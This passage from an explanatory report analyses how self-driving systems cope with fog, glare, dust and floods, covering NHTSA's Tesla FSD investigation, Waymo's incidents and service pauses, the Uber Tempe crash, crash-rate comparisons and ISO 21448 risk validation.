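Raising the threshold removes about nine-tenths of the false alarms, which drivers would probably like, but it also quadruples the misses. Overall accuracy still improves because good views are much more common than poor ones. An engineer who reported only accuracy, or only complaints about false alarms, would conclude that the software had improved. The agency avoids this problem by requesting all four counts.

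Reducing needless braking involves the same trade-off. If FSD requires stronger evidence of an obstacle so that it no longer brakes for dust plumes, it may also miss a real van that appears only faintly in the camera image. The agency's questions about false braking cover every relevant update since 1 April 2023.

It also asks how Tesla made each change, and lists threshold tuning, larger datasets and better labels as examples. Tuning a threshold to reduce needless braking raises the miss rate, whereas more images of dust or more accurate labels can reduce both. A drop in needless braking is therefore weak evidence of improvement until Tesla discloses the method and the miss rate. The start date is almost eight months before the fatal crash, so Tesla's answer may also show whether any such change was already in use when the crash happened.

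Error counts do not measure timing. An alert that sounds half a second before impact counts as a true positive for the classifier, although it comes too late for the driver to act. The agency has therefore requested the time from when the obscured area first comes into view until the software recognises it, from initial detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. If recognition takes 1.5 seconds, the alert follows 0.5 seconds later, and the driver brakes 2.5 seconds after that, a car at 90 km/h travels about 113 metres before it begins to slow.

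NHTSA also asks Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and asks for the visibility range or fog density where Tesla knows it. The detection distance is V in the stopping rule. With these distances, the agency could calculate the highest safe speed in each kind of fog and compare it with the cars' speeds when they crashed. If Tesla has never measured these distances, it has been selling a system with a large unmeasured risk in fog.

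### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers.

Losing the sound probably matters more than the colour. A driver squinting into low sun may not look at the screen but can still hear a chime. El Jouhri and colleagues found no significant difference between red and blue warnings, though they did not test yellow.

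If most of the alerts in 2024 were false, the "cry wolf" effect could justify a quieter alert. The error counts that Tesla has to supply should show whether most were false. A company could also reserve the chime for the most serious cases. NHTSA asks whether drivers can swipe an alert away or turn it off, and what confidence value triggers each alert.

For every crash, the agency wants the number of visibility alerts during the drive, divided into visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver never receives. If a car logged a degraded view but displayed nothing, it detected the problem but failed to warn the driver. A change to the alert rules might fix that, but better cameras or more training would not. If the log contains no alert, the problem probably lies in detection.

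### Photon counting and "all conditions"

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. A camera's image processor normally turns the sensor's raw brightness readings into a picture, and this step can lose detail in the brightest and darkest areas. Photon counting presumably means the neural network receives the raw readings instead.

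This could help FSD detect a car in an area that image processing had turned white, but not where the sensor's pixels had already saturated. It also could not restore contrast that fog had removed, so the claim about glare, even if correct, doesn't extend to fog or dust.

NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. It has also asked whether Tesla changed the thresholds of its degradation classifiers because of photon counting. If engineers believed they had solved glare, they might have set the software to report it less often. If they were wrong, FSD would have lost some warnings in conditions where it still needed them.

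The July request also lists 15 public statements by Tesla or Elon Musk. For each, Tesla must say whether it is accurate, whether it implies more capability than FSD has, and whether the company has revised it or plans to. The statements include Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", a Tesla post saying it "can drive in whiteout conditions", and another saying it isn't limited to specific conditions.

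These statements matter to a visibility investigation because the driver of a Level 2 car decides when conditions are good enough to use the system. After the first four crashes, NHTSA suspected that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which FSD operates (its operational design domain). A driver who believes FSD works in a whiteout has little reason to switch it off in fog.

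Nothing published so far shows that any of the drivers in the nine crashes had read such a post. Tesla can also cite a footnote on its website stating that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The agency has asked Tesla for its research into what customers believe about FSD in poor visibility, which would be better evidence than the posts or the footnote.

### Tesla's response

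The July request contained 24 questions, with answers due on 12 August 2026. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of them, saying it needed the time to find and compile the material, and the agency agreed the next day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The new deadline of 23 September applied to the questions about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", individual crashes, software changes, driver alerts and needless braking, among others. The classifier error counts, detection distances and explanation of the yellow alert were still due in August.

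As of early December 2026, no reply from Tesla to these questions was public, and no recall or decision to close the case had been announced. Much of the evidence may never become public. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation were either fully redacted or requests for redaction. Tesla argues that publishing its crash data would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing how its software works and how the company investigates incidents. Other companies could probably learn something from the data, but withholding the data also prevents outside researchers from checking Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes.

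Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when the agency upgraded the case in March, according to Transport Topics. Electrek says an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could last until around September 2027. On 4 December 2026, the agency closed a separate petition about sudden acceleration in Tesla vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*.

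Tesla's public defence of FSD relies on its overall safety record. The company counted one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged over 12 months in North America, compared with one per 660,164 miles for the average US driver, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Teslas driven manually with active safety features had one per 2,031,221 miles, so FSD's advantage over a similar car is about threefold.

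An average over all weather is a poor measure of safety in fog. If one mile in 200 had dangerously poor visibility and FSD's collision rate were ten times higher there, its overall rate would rise by only 4.5%, and FSD would still have a large advantage in Tesla's figures. Some FSD users may also switch the system off before they enter fog, whereas drivers of manual cars still have to drive through it.

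### What version 15 changed

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla promises improved speed handling in "inclement weather". Tesla's announcement describes the new behaviour as "more natural". That could mean that cars slow down sooner in fog, or that they make fewer of the slowdowns drivers find annoying. Tesla hasn't published speeds or visibility ranges that would show which it means.

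The new version also has an upgraded vision encoder, the part of the network that converts camera images into a form the rest of the software can use. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos. If the videos showed enough fog and dust, they could reduce FSD's epistemic uncertainty in such scenes, but not its aleatoric uncertainty.

Tesla credits the encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate", but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that the company has not defined a critical intervention or the baseline. If the measure counts drivers stepping in, it leaves out hazards that drivers don't notice. A driver who can't see a stopped van through dust has no reason to intervene, so a crash like those in the investigation could happen on a drive with no interventions.

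Tesla's driver monitoring can now track the attention of more people in hats and sunglasses, which should help in low sun. It has also become less strict in the driver profiles that use higher speeds. Drivers using those profiles have the least time to react if FSD misses something, though Tesla may have good evidence that they were receiving too many reminders.

Few of the cars under investigation had received the new software by early December. Tesla planned to release it widely that month, and the first installations that independent trackers recorded were all on Model Ys with its newer AI4 computer. Cars with the previous computer run a reduced form of version 14, and Tesla has not said whether they will get version 15. Some of the fleet might therefore not benefit, even if the new software is a large improvement.

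### What nine crashes can prove

The nine crashes show that FSD's degradation detection has failed more than once on public roads, in conditions that the agency calls common. They are stronger evidence of such failures than tests with simulated fog, because they involved real cars, drivers and weather. Drivers therefore can't always rely on FSD to tell them when its cameras can't see.

The nine crashes do not establish how often FSD fails in reduced visibility. Nine among 3.2 million vehicles is about one per 356,000, but most of those cars will have spent little time in thick fog or dust, and some owners rarely use FSD. A useful rate requires the distance that Teslas drove with FSD engaged in reduced visibility. If that was 10 million miles, they had one crash per 1.1 million miles, about five times worse than FSD's average for major collisions. If it was 1 billion miles, they had one per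 111 million, about 18 times better than that average. Both comparisons ignore differences in which crashes count.

Even if the distance driven were known, chance would make the estimated crash rate very uncertain. If crashes occur independently, nine crashes are consistent with a long-term average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance.

The sample also includes only crashes. When degradation detection works, the driver slows down or takes over, and there is usually nothing to report. Even if a system warned drivers in time in 999 of 1,000 cases, many of its crash reports would still describe a late warning or none. The late alerts in the nine crashes therefore show how the system fails, but not what share of alerts are late. Tesla's counts of true positives and false negatives could provide that share, if its test data are representative of real roads.

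The crashes also don't show whether FSD is worse than an unaided driver, because people crash in glare and fog too. A fair comparison would need crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads in the same weather. Tesla could estimate how much driving happens in each kind of weather by matching the time and place of each drive with weather records. It could also use the sun's position and the road's direction to calculate when a car was heading into low sun.

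### Crashes that may be missing from the count

The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with the system engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

Tesla has to search its records for crashes that occurred while FSD was engaged and visibility was poor. The search can miss a crash if the car transmits no data after the impact or if the record has no label for dust. Poor visibility is especially difficult to identify. If Tesla relied on alerts from its own degradation detection, it would overlook many of the crashes in which that detection had failed.

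NHTSA seems to have noticed this problem. In its 2024 request, it said that relevant crashes included those in which the car had detected poor visibility or a customer had alleged it. A crash in which the software missed the fog and no customer complained fit neither description, though the wording did not exclude it. By July 2026, the agency had added crashes in which someone identified poor visibility in a later assessment.

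It also cut the period before a crash in which FSD must have been engaged for the crash to count, from 30 seconds to 15. Tesla's safety report uses 5 seconds. If a driver took over from FSD 8 seconds before hitting a vehicle in fog, the crash would count in the investigation but not in Tesla's published collision rate for FSD.

Reviewing crashes by hand can correct bad labels, but it is slow. In a separate investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, Tesla had 8,313 records to check by hand and could review about 300 a day, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). Some records will still be unclear after review. When NHTSA analysed 956 crashes for an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, it set aside 131 as indeterminate.

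Reports can also arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which opened a separate audit of Tesla's reporting, NHTSA said it had identified numerous reports of crashes that had happened at least several months earlier.

The number of missing crashes is unknown, but even a small share of Tesla's reports would change the total. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance systems in July 2026. If 2% of them happened in glare, fog or dust, that month would add about five crashes to the nine.

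## Driverless fleets in bad weather: incidents, service pauses and crash rates

A Tesla owner decides when the weather is too bad for Full Self-Driving, whereas the operator of a driverless fleet decides for all its cars at once and can take them off the road before a storm arrives. Waymo did so several times in 2026. Its overall crash record is very good, but its cars have blocked a street in fog and driven into water that their software had partly classified as a hazard.

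### Five cars in San Francisco fog

Just before 6 a.m. on 11 April 2023, five Waymo cars drove into dense fog in San Francisco and pulled over on a residential street. They stopped so close together that other drivers could not get past, and some flashed their headlights to make the cars move. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog* (2023), the cars drove off within minutes, as the fog began to clear.

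The cars had detected that they could not see well enough and had reached a minimal risk condition on their own, as a driverless system should, but they stopped in places that caused a problem together. A place at the kerb can be safe for one car and still close the street if four others stop beside it. All five cars met the same fog and presumably ran much the same software, so it isn't surprising that they stopped at about the same time. Other shared causes have stopped more cars. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions a power outage in San Francisco that left Waymo cars standing in the middle of streets, and at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis that stopped in traffic in a Chinese city.

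Waymo did not say how far the five cars could see, so it is unclear whether they were too cautious. It told Jalopnik that it was planning updates to improve "fog and parking performance". If the updates let cars keep driving in fog that had previously stopped them, they would have made this kind of blockage less likely but also made the cars more likely to drive when visibility was too poor.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

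On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

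Waymo recalled the driving software on 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA wrote in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the defective software may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads.

Floodwater hides the road even in clear air. A car's sensors can detect the water's surface but may not be able to measure its depth. According to AccuWeather, water that looks shallow can conceal washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles or a strong current. Observing the water for longer from the same place might not reveal its depth or what lies beneath it.

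The Tesla investigation involved missed detections, but the San Antonio car detected the hazard, at least in part, and then made the wrong decision. Slowing down is a good response to uncertainty in fog, but deep water can carry away even a slow car. In a flood, slowing gives the car more time to assess the water, which helps only if the car will stop when it remains unsure.

A simple calculation shows how little doubt should be enough to stop the car. Let q be the probability that the water is too deep, L the harm from driving into deep water, and c the cost of stopping for water that was in fact shallow. Stopping is the better choice if

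q > c / (c + L)

If losing the car to a flood is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is untraversable is above about 1%. A car that has classified water as "potentially untraversable" has presumably estimated a higher probability than that, so driving on was an overconfident decision.

Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in the recall report. Its software may have underestimated the probability of deep water, or the planner may have had a rule that allowed the car to continue anyway. The defect was limited to faster roads, where stopping carries a greater risk of a rear-end collision, so engineers may have required stronger evidence before the car would stop. That would be the same trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms that arises with phantom braking, but Waymo has not confirmed this explanation.

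### Partial recognition in the Tempe crash

In an earlier and much worse case of partial recognition, an Uber test vehicle with an operator in the driver's seat killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed what the software did in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

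| Time before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
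| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car was about 108 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. At 44 mph (71 km/h), with a 1-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², the hardest the software allowed, the car needed about 48 metres to stop. It had ample room to stop but didn't use it because the software never predicted that the pedestrian would cross.

The software discarded an object's tracking history every time it changed the classification, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways. It also predicted that unknown objects would stay still, when it should have allowed for a wider range of movement because it had not identified them.

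When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. After the delay, the software began to slow the car only gently, because it did not brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). If the brakes had taken effect at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph.

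The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for inadequately assessing risk and supervising its operators.

Although the Uber crash happened at night, darkness was probably not the main problem for the software. The road had street lighting, radar and lidar work without ambient light, and the system reported no sensor failures. Darkness may still have made the pedestrian harder to classify from the camera images. Uber had ruled out testing in heavy rain and snow but set no limits based on light. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

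### Weather limits and service pauses

Waymo first responded to the San Antonio flood on the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict service at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits narrowed the operational design domain but did not change what a car would do if it reached deep water anyway. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May that the permanent remedy was still in development.

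On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, a storm hit Atlanta and an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water in Midtown. Waymo said the storm developed so quickly that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. A limit triggered by official alerts would have come too late. Waymo also monitors live weather, but this did not keep the car out of the water.

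AccuWeather reports that on the same day, a Waymo carrying Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, drove through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, then in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of forecasts of severe weather. Including Nashville, the pauses covered six cities.

Heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area on 18 November, and several Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco. One blocked a flooded intersection near the Panhandle, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo announced in its app at around 11 a.m. that service was suspended, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

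Waymo acted earlier the following week, stopping service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November after several days of talks with the city about forecasts of heavy rain and coastal flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* quotes the company's explanation: "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads."

Pausing service is sound practice, because a parked fleet can't drive into floodwater or obstruct emergency vehicles. The drawback is that some passengers will drive themselves through the storm instead, but a company that doubts its cars can handle the weather should not send them out. Both November decisions concerned rain and flooding, which forecasters can often predict at least a day ahead. A patch of dense fog or a dust cloud may arrive with much less warning.

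### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020.

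The human figure comes from police records and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates, and covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

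An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a similar reduction in injury crashes. It analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024 and excluded those that a typical driver would not have reported to the police. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, an analysis by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adjusts for the time of day and day of the week.

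| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Any reported injury | 82% |
| | | Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Scanlon and colleagues, to September 2025 | 127 million | Any reported injury | 82% |
| | | Serious injury or death | 90% |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2021 to 2024 | 50 million | Any injury | 81% |
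| | | Any police-reportable crash | 68% |

All three analyses depend on Waymo's mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the distance driven, and that other operators don't publish their driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate those operators' crash rates in any weather.

Some of the reduction in injuries may come from empty cars, since a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) finds that empty cars account for 52% of driverless crashes in the federal reports, and for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often human and automated crashes cause injuries. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated, which don't depend on passengers, also fell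 by 82%. That is good evidence that most of the reduction is real. But an injury rate still leaves out some dangerous decisions. The car lost in San Antonio was empty, so it added no injury to Waymo's figures.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. For example, if a driver swerves around a Waymo that has stopped in fog and hits a cyclist, the crash is not counted, although it would be if the driver had hit the Waymo. Waymo has a reasonable motive for this rule, because police data do not include vehicles that nobody hit, but the rule excludes some of the harm that a badly placed stop could cause.

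Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes is in rear-end crashes, the type that poor visibility is most likely to cause. There were 88, compared with an expected 169. Waymo's cars were probably the ones hit in most of these. Among the more serious rear-end crashes in federal reports from 2021 to 2024, Jang found that driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. For human drivers, the ratio was one to one. Driverless cars therefore seem good at not running into vehicles ahead, at least in the conditions they usually drive in.

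Waymo does not break its results down by weather. It argues that comparing drivers in the same places accounts for many differences in conditions, and says that there is not enough data on how much people drive in each condition to make finer comparisons. But Waymo could publish its own crash rate in fog or heavy rain without data on human drivers, by matching its mileage with weather records, as Tesla could.

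Darkness is easier to study than bad weather because it comes every night. Scanlon and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic data and found that human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at roughly two to six times the average. Waymo's injury rate was significantly lower than the human rate in every period they examined. This is good evidence that its cars are safer than the average driver on city streets at night, but weaker evidence that they see well in the dark, because drunk and tired drivers raise the human rate in those hours.

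### Higher odds at dawn and dusk

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) appears to show that automated cars have a problem with changing light. The study compared 548 crashes of Level 4 cars in California with crashes of human-driven cars, matching each automated crash with five human ones by location, road type, day of the week and time of day. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 0.335 for rain.

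The study compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, so the first figure cannot show that automated cars are five times as likely as people to crash at dusk. As an invented example, suppose human drivers and a driverless fleet cover the same distance in the same conditions.

| | Human crashes | Driverless crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 100 | 50 |
| All other times | 900 | 90 |

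The driverless fleet has half as many crashes as human drivers at dawn and dusk, and a tenth as many at other times. It has 50 crashes at dawn or dusk for every 90 at other times, whereas human drivers have 100 for every 900. The odds ratio for a crash happening at dawn or dusk is therefore 5, even though the driverless fleet is safer in both conditions. An odds ratio above 1 could mean that automated cars lose part of their safety advantage at dawn and dusk, that they are less safe than human drivers then, or that they do a larger share of their driving at those times.

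The estimate is also based on few crashes. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that 2.55% of the 548 automated crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk. The share was higher, 4.89%, in the full set of about 35,000 human crashes, so the direction of the result reversed after matching and adjusting for other factors.

Matching by time of day makes this reversal hard to interpret. Two crashes at the same place at 6:30 p.m. usually happen in similar light. Their recorded lighting differs mainly if they fell in different seasons, or if the people who filled in the forms disagreed about what counts as dusk. An odds ratio based on such pairs may therefore reflect seasonal differences and inconsistent reporting as much as camera performance.

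Other reasons for caution are that the crashes date from 2016 to 2022, when much of the driving was testing, and that the data include cars that a human was driving at the time. By Abdel-Aty and Ding's figures, that was true of about 44% of the rear-end crashes involving Level 4 cars. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid objects that the study does not describe the systems in detail and that its statistical approach "blurs the specific problems". Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows, reflections and rapid changes in light confuse the sensors, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

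Later research doesn't settle whether low sun makes driverless cars more likely to crash. Jang considers the two studies' results not directly comparable, because the later one covers only driverless operation and examines which types of crash occur, not whether they are more likely in matched conditions. Scanlon and colleagues divided the day by clock time, not by the sun's position. Low sun therefore remains a reasonable concern, but there is no reliable crash rate for driverless cars in those conditions.

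The favourable result for rain needs the same caution. An odds ratio of 0.335 could mean that automated cars handle rain well, or that companies kept them off the road when it rained hard, as Uber did in its Tempe tests.

### Human crash rates in rain and fog

Researchers need a crash rate for human drivers in fog to judge whether driverless cars are safer in those conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding give crash rates by weather in their supplement, apparently per million vehicle-miles.

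| Weather | Human-driven cars | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Cloudy | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Rain | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Fog | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that people crash 25% less often per mile in fog than in clear weather. Drivers may take more care in fog, but the difference more likely comes from how the rates were calculated. The formula in the supplement divides crashes by the average daily traffic over a year, with no term for how much of that traffic drove in fog. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not explain how they split the traffic by weather.

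The rates for automated cars are even less reliable. The same supplement lists 150 crashes in about 6 million autonomous miles in 2022, or 25 per million miles, so the much lower rates in the table must use a different measure of distance. Abdel-Aty and Ding say a direct comparison is "still not viable" because the two groups' exposure differs so much.

The share of crashes that happened in fog is also weak evidence. It was 0.91% for the 548 automated crashes and 0.33% for the human ones, but that means only five automated crashes in fog, when the human share would predict about two. The difference could be due to chance or to companies testing many of these cars in foggy San Francisco.

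The US government estimate mentioned earlier, that fog contributes to about 40,000 crashes a year, also doesn't include the distance driven in fog. These sources provide no trustworthy human crash rate for fog, let alone one for fog of a given visibility range. Without such a rate, Waymo's crash rate in fog can't be fairly compared with that of human drivers, even if Waymo publishes its mileage in fog.

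### What a pause removes from the average

A fleet's overall crash rate is the average of its rates in different conditions, weighted by the distance it drives in each. When a fleet pauses service in some of the worst conditions, it drives no distance in them, so they don't count toward its average, but the human benchmark still includes people who drove in those conditions.

This makes the comparison slightly unfair to human drivers, but it can't explain Waymo's large advantage. If people did 0.5% of their driving in weather that would make Waymo pause, and crashed four times as often in it, removing those miles would lower the human injury rate from 3.77 to about 3.71 per million miles. Waymo's advantage would still be about 82%.

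Waymo's average crash rate, like Tesla's, is weak evidence of how safely its cars drive in fog. If 0.1% of Waymo's miles, about 271,000, had been in dense fog, and its cars had crashed there at ten times the average human rate, they would have had about ten injury crashes. Even if all ten were added to the present total, Waymo's advantage would fall only from 82% to 81%. Service pauses make a high crash rate in fog even harder to detect because they further reduce the small number of foggy miles.

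Publishing crash rates by weather would help, but comparisons within a broad category such as "rain" could still mislead. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in light rain and 12 in torrential rain, and a tenth of their rainy miles are in torrential rain. Their average rate in rain is 4.8. A fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers in light rain, and suspends service in torrential rain, has a rate of 4. It would appear 17% safer in rain only because it didn't drive in the most dangerous conditions.

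Researchers could fix this by comparing the fleet only with people who drove in the same places at the same hours, which would exclude human driving during a pause. They have already shown that matching by location matters. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe an early driverless deployment in San Francisco that used areas with below-average crash risk. After the commercial launch, the cars drove mostly in busier areas, and the expected human crash rate for their mix of streets was more than 30% above the county's. The researchers recommend that developers publish more detailed mileage, and note that the exact place and time of driving would make it possible to account for many other influences on risk. Those details would also help researchers account for weather. Waymo already publishes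 its mileage by small map area, so adding the hour, with suitable protection for passengers' privacy, would be a modest step.

### Fog that arrives in mid-trip

A Level 4 system has to drive safely only within its operational design domain, and a robotaxi isn't expected to carry passengers through a hurricane. Waymo could therefore argue that a fleet that stays off the road in dense fog doesn't need to be safe there. That argument would hold if the fleet never drove in fog, because its crash rate there would be irrelevant.

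But cars can already be on the road when the weather changes. The five cars in San Francisco were driving when they met the fog, the car in Atlanta reached deep water before any official alert, and cars stalled in the November rain before Waymo suspended service. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 3,000 an hour on average, so some of its cars will often be carrying passengers when the weather suddenly changes.

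A pause can still remove most of the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fog lasts three hours in a city where 200 robotaxis are driving at an average of 30 km/h. If they kept driving, they would cover 18,000 km in fog. If each took five minutes to find a safe place to stop, they would cover 500 km, about 3% as much. But those 500 km would include the most dangerous moments, when each car entered the fog at a speed chosen for clear air.

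The danger in those moments depends on the road. With a 1-second reaction time on wet tarmac, a car doing 40 km/h on a city street needs about 27 metres to stop, so it has little to correct even in thick fog. At 105 km/h on a freeway, it needs about 136 metres. If a stopped lorry came into view 50 metres ahead, the car would hit it at about 94 km/h. The argument for staying off the road is much stronger for city streets than for freeways, where stopping safely is also harder. Waymo suspended its freeway service across the country in November 2026, after California barred its cars from freeways over incidents with construction sites and emergency vehicles. Fog was not the reason for the ban, and the problem will return if the service resumes.

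Even if a fleet avoids fog, its cars still have to detect it within seconds, slow down before the next obstacle comes into range, and stop somewhere that does not endanger or trap anyone else. This is easier than driving for hours in fog, and a company could test it separately. The cars in San Francisco detected the fog in 2023 but blocked a street. The San Antonio car detected its hazard and slowed, but did not stop.

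Pausing service also becomes less practical as fleets move to harsher climates. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing its cars in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times. None of the cities included in its published crash rates gets much snow. Waymo can tolerate losing a day or two of service to a storm in San Francisco, but a Denver service that paused for every snowfall would be of limited use in winter. Waymo will have good commercial reasons to shorten its pauses there, and the extra hours of service will be in conditions that its current record barely covers.

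## How developers try to measure residual risk before release

A company that wants to run robotaxis through a Denver winter has to judge the risk before it has a crash record in those conditions. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that can arise even when a system works as designed, gives developers a process for doing this. It offers many methods but sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain.

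### The process in ISO 21448

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the process clause by clause. Developers first describe the system and the conditions in which it should work. They then list the ways the whole vehicle could behave dangerously, such as holding its speed towards a stopped van in fog. They may drop a behaviour from the analysis if people could generally control the consequences or if nobody would come to harm. For each remaining behaviour, they set an acceptance criterion, the amount of risk they will tolerate.

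Developers then search for weaknesses in the system and for the triggering conditions that expose them. For example, they might find that the detector misses grey vehicles at low contrast, and that fog, dust and a dirty lens all lower the contrast. They can improve the detector or restrict the system from operating in thick fog, then repeat the analysis on the changed system.

Once no more changes seem necessary, developers choose tests and give each one a validation target, a result that would support the acceptance criterion, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event. They test known hazardous scenarios in simulation, on tracks or on roads. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long fleet tests, and developers must argue from the results that the chance of meeting a hazardous one is small enough. After a final review and release, they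 monitor the cars on the road, partly to check whether their estimate of residual risk was right.

Developers can justify an acceptance criterion by showing that the system prevents more harm than it causes, that it is at least as safe as a comparable system already in use, or that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Which justification they choose matters because a robotaxi could prevent more deaths than it causes over a year and still be more dangerous in fog than a careful driver.

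Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find that the SOTIF standard has few firm requirements, and that these are abstract. Its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy do not require developers to quantify risk. The first screening ignores exposure and treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions. The standard also does not define "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions depend on the term.

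### What a record without deaths can prove

The most direct way to measure the risk is to drive until the record is long enough. Suppose deaths happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−λn). If λ were so high that this chance fell below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so a developer with a clean record can rule out any rate above the one that solves

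e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An annex to ISO 21448 gives the reverse calculation, which finds how far a car must drive without an event to meet a given limit.

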